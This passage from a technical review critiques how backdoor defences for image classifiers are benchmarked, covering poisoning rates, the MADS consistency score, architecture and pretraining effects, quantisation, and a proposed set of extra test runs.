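Pretraining may account for part of the gap. The undefended ViT-B/16 reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 72–79% for the convolutional networks, and it was almost certainly pretrained on a larger dataset. Zhu and colleagues, who developed the removable-branch defence TR, attack transformers by fine-tuning a clean pretrained model on poisoned data, and they note that this separates the ordinary task from the backdoor from the start. A defence designed to separate the two while the network learns both therefore faces a different problem. A fair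 comparison also needs a pretrained convolutional network.

Wu and colleagues found that attacks whose trigger depends on the image, including WaNet, generally worked less well on VGG19-BN than on networks with skip connections. They suggest that skip connections may amplify the backdoor's signal. A low ASR on VGG19-BN can therefore come from a weak attack rather than an effective defence, so the tester has to measure the undefended ASR for every architecture.

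### Accuracy lost with no attack, and ten repeated runs

On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, PDB kept the most accuracy of the defences in the table but still lost about eight points. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) lost no accuracy on average, although Zhao and Wressnegger measured a loss of 11 points on CIFAR-10. The accuracy loss on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of the loss on another.

*TARE* (2026) uses a second network to measure how much a defence itself reduces accuracy, separately from any accuracy lost to the attack. The tester trains this network in the same way as the first but on unpoisoned data, applies the same defence to both, and measures how much accuracy the unpoisoned network loses.

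Abad and colleagues found that ASRs were unstable across ten repeats, but they repeated only one setting, a patch attack on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy hardly changed across the repeats for most defences. The 0.5% rate was the lowest nonzero rate they used, and ASR may vary less at higher rates. Still, the 3.5-point gap between PDB and NAD at a 1% rate is too small to rank them.

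### A consistency score that rewards failure

To compare defences across datasets, Abad and colleagues introduce the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For each experiment e, they average a defence's ASR over the datasets to get μ_e, then measure how far the individual results lie from that average:

$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\big|\text{ASR}_{e,i}-\mu_e\big|$$

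Here E is the number of experiments and |D| is the number of datasets. Suppose a defence leaves ASRs of 2%, 5% and 20% on three datasets. The average is 9%, the distances from it are 7, 4 and 11 points, and the score is about 7.3. A low score means the ASR is consistent.

A defence can score well on consistency without being useful. One that does nothing and leaves attack success rates (ASRs) of 98%, 99% and 100% scores about 0.7, and one that damages every network so badly that none ever outputs the target label gets a perfect score of zero.

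The three defences with scores near zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU's clean accuracy was 1–2% and Trap and Replace's was 12–15%. PDB produced no results on ImageNet-1K, so its score can only compare MNIST with CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues point out these failures themselves. Listing each dataset's ASR beside its clean accuracy would make the score unnecessary.

### What the survey leaves uncertain

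Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings throughout and acknowledge that this probably underestimates several methods. Wu and colleagues found that the pruning settings of ANP and CLP strongly affect ASR and clean accuracy, so a poor result with defaults may reflect the settings more than the method. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger has little basis for choosing better settings.

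Failed runs make the averages harder to compare. PDB, incompatibility clustering and AIBD did not all finish within the ten-hour limit, and some ImageNet runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. If a method fails mainly in the harder settings, its average mostly covers the easier ones.

Abad and colleagues give the number of defences as 16 in their abstract and list of selected methods, but as 15 in other passages. They include only 13 in the main comparisons because they tested the three model detectors separately.

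### BackdoorBench on more classes and other poisoning rates

BackdoorBench includes CIFAR-10, GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. At a 5% poisoning rate on PreAct-ResNet18, Wu and colleagues found that most defences had much lower defence effectiveness rates (DER) on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. Most defences scored well against the patch trigger. Scores against the Blended attack were low on all four datasets, so that attack remains a useful baseline.

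A smaller finding by Wu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 also did not hold on CIFAR-100. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network on images poisoned with a patch in one top corner, the same patch in the other top corner could trigger the backdoor, but a patch in a bottom corner could not.

They also varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10. With no defence, the ASR mostly rose with the rate. It also rose after filters such as Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which tend to miss more poisoned images when there are more of them. After plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and repair with Neural Cleanse, the ASR first rose and then fell sharply as the rate increased.

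This peak probably has two causes. At very low poisoning rates, the network hardly learns the trigger, so adding poisoned images strengthens the backdoor. At high rates, fine-tuning on clean images becomes better at removing the backdoor.

Wu and colleagues attribute the second effect to a poorer fit to clean images, which they measured for a label-consistent attack at a 10% poisoning rate. In their explanation, the network's larger errors cause larger weight changes, which disturb the backdoor. But at that rate the attack poisons every image in the target class, so this may not explain the fall for dirty-label attacks.

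*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) gives an explanation that does not depend on a poor fit. At a 10% poisoning rate, the network's latent representations of triggered and clean images form separate groups, so adjusting the final layer can break the link between the trigger and the target label. At 1%, the representations are mixed together, and the repair has to change the earlier layers too. To compare the two explanations, a tester could run dirty-label attacks at several rates, measuring the loss on clean images before repair and the ASR after tuning only the final layer.

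The best poisoning rate for one defence can be the worst for another. Several of the repair tests described earlier used a 10% rate, which may have made methods based on fine-tuning look more effective than they are. ABL's results can change completely between neighbouring rates. Against the label-consistent attack, none of the 500 images it isolated were poisoned at a 5% rate, while all 500 were at 10%.

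### The same dataset with a different setup

*TARE* reports that the same defences gave very different results in two CIFAR-10 setups. In BackdoorBench's pipeline, with PreAct-ResNet18 and a 10% poisoning rate, a patch attack's ASR was 1.5% after fine-tuning and 1.4% after NAD. In a second setup, with ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate, the ASR was 37% and 48% after the same repair settings. Fine-tuning cleared the backdoor from all 11 networks in the first setup but from only one of eight in the second. The lower poisoning rate may explain part of the difference, but the network architecture also differed.

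Numerical precision is another setting to check, because owners often quantise a network before using it, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested how well five defences detect backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. With 8-bit weights, the patch attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the combined detection rate fell from 20% to zero. With simulated 4-bit weights, Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor on GTSRB but missed it on CIFAR-10.

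The fall from 20% to zero seems to be a loss of two detections in ten tests, with one test for each pairing of a defence and a dataset, so it is weak evidence about quantisation in general. Part of the fall may also have a technical cause, because Neural Cleanse needs gradients to search for a trigger and PyTorch's 8-bit layers normally don't provide them. A defender who has the full-precision network can run the detector before quantising, then measure clean accuracy again afterwards.

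### The smallest useful set of extra runs

A claim that a defence works beyond CIFAR-10 and GTSRB needs tests with at least one dataset with many more classes, one transformer and a wider range of poisoning rates. The table lists these additions to the earlier test suite. Each attack uses three random draws.

| What changes | Networks to train | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| More classes | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18; patch and Blended at 0.1% and 1% | 12 | 3 |
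| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18; patch and Blended at 0.5% and 10% | 12 | Already in the suite |
| Architecture | CIFAR-10, pretrained ViT-B/16; patch and Blended at 5% | 6 | 3 |
| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18; patch and Blended at 5% | 6 | 3 |

This adds 45 networks to the suite's 66. The poisoning rates for Tiny ImageNet are low because each class has only 500 training images. At a rate of 1%, the 1,000 poisoned images make up two-thirds of the target class, while at 0.1%, the 100 poisoned images make up about one-sixth. If an attack's undefended ASR is below 90% at the 0.1% rate, the tester should raise the rate until the ASR reaches 90%.

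The earlier rules on fixed settings, clean networks and timeouts also apply here. If a defence works on the pretrained ResNet-18 but fails on the transformer, the architecture is the likely cause. If it fails on both, the tester should suspect pretraining first. A claim about full-sized photographs would still need runs on ImageNet-1K or a similar dataset.
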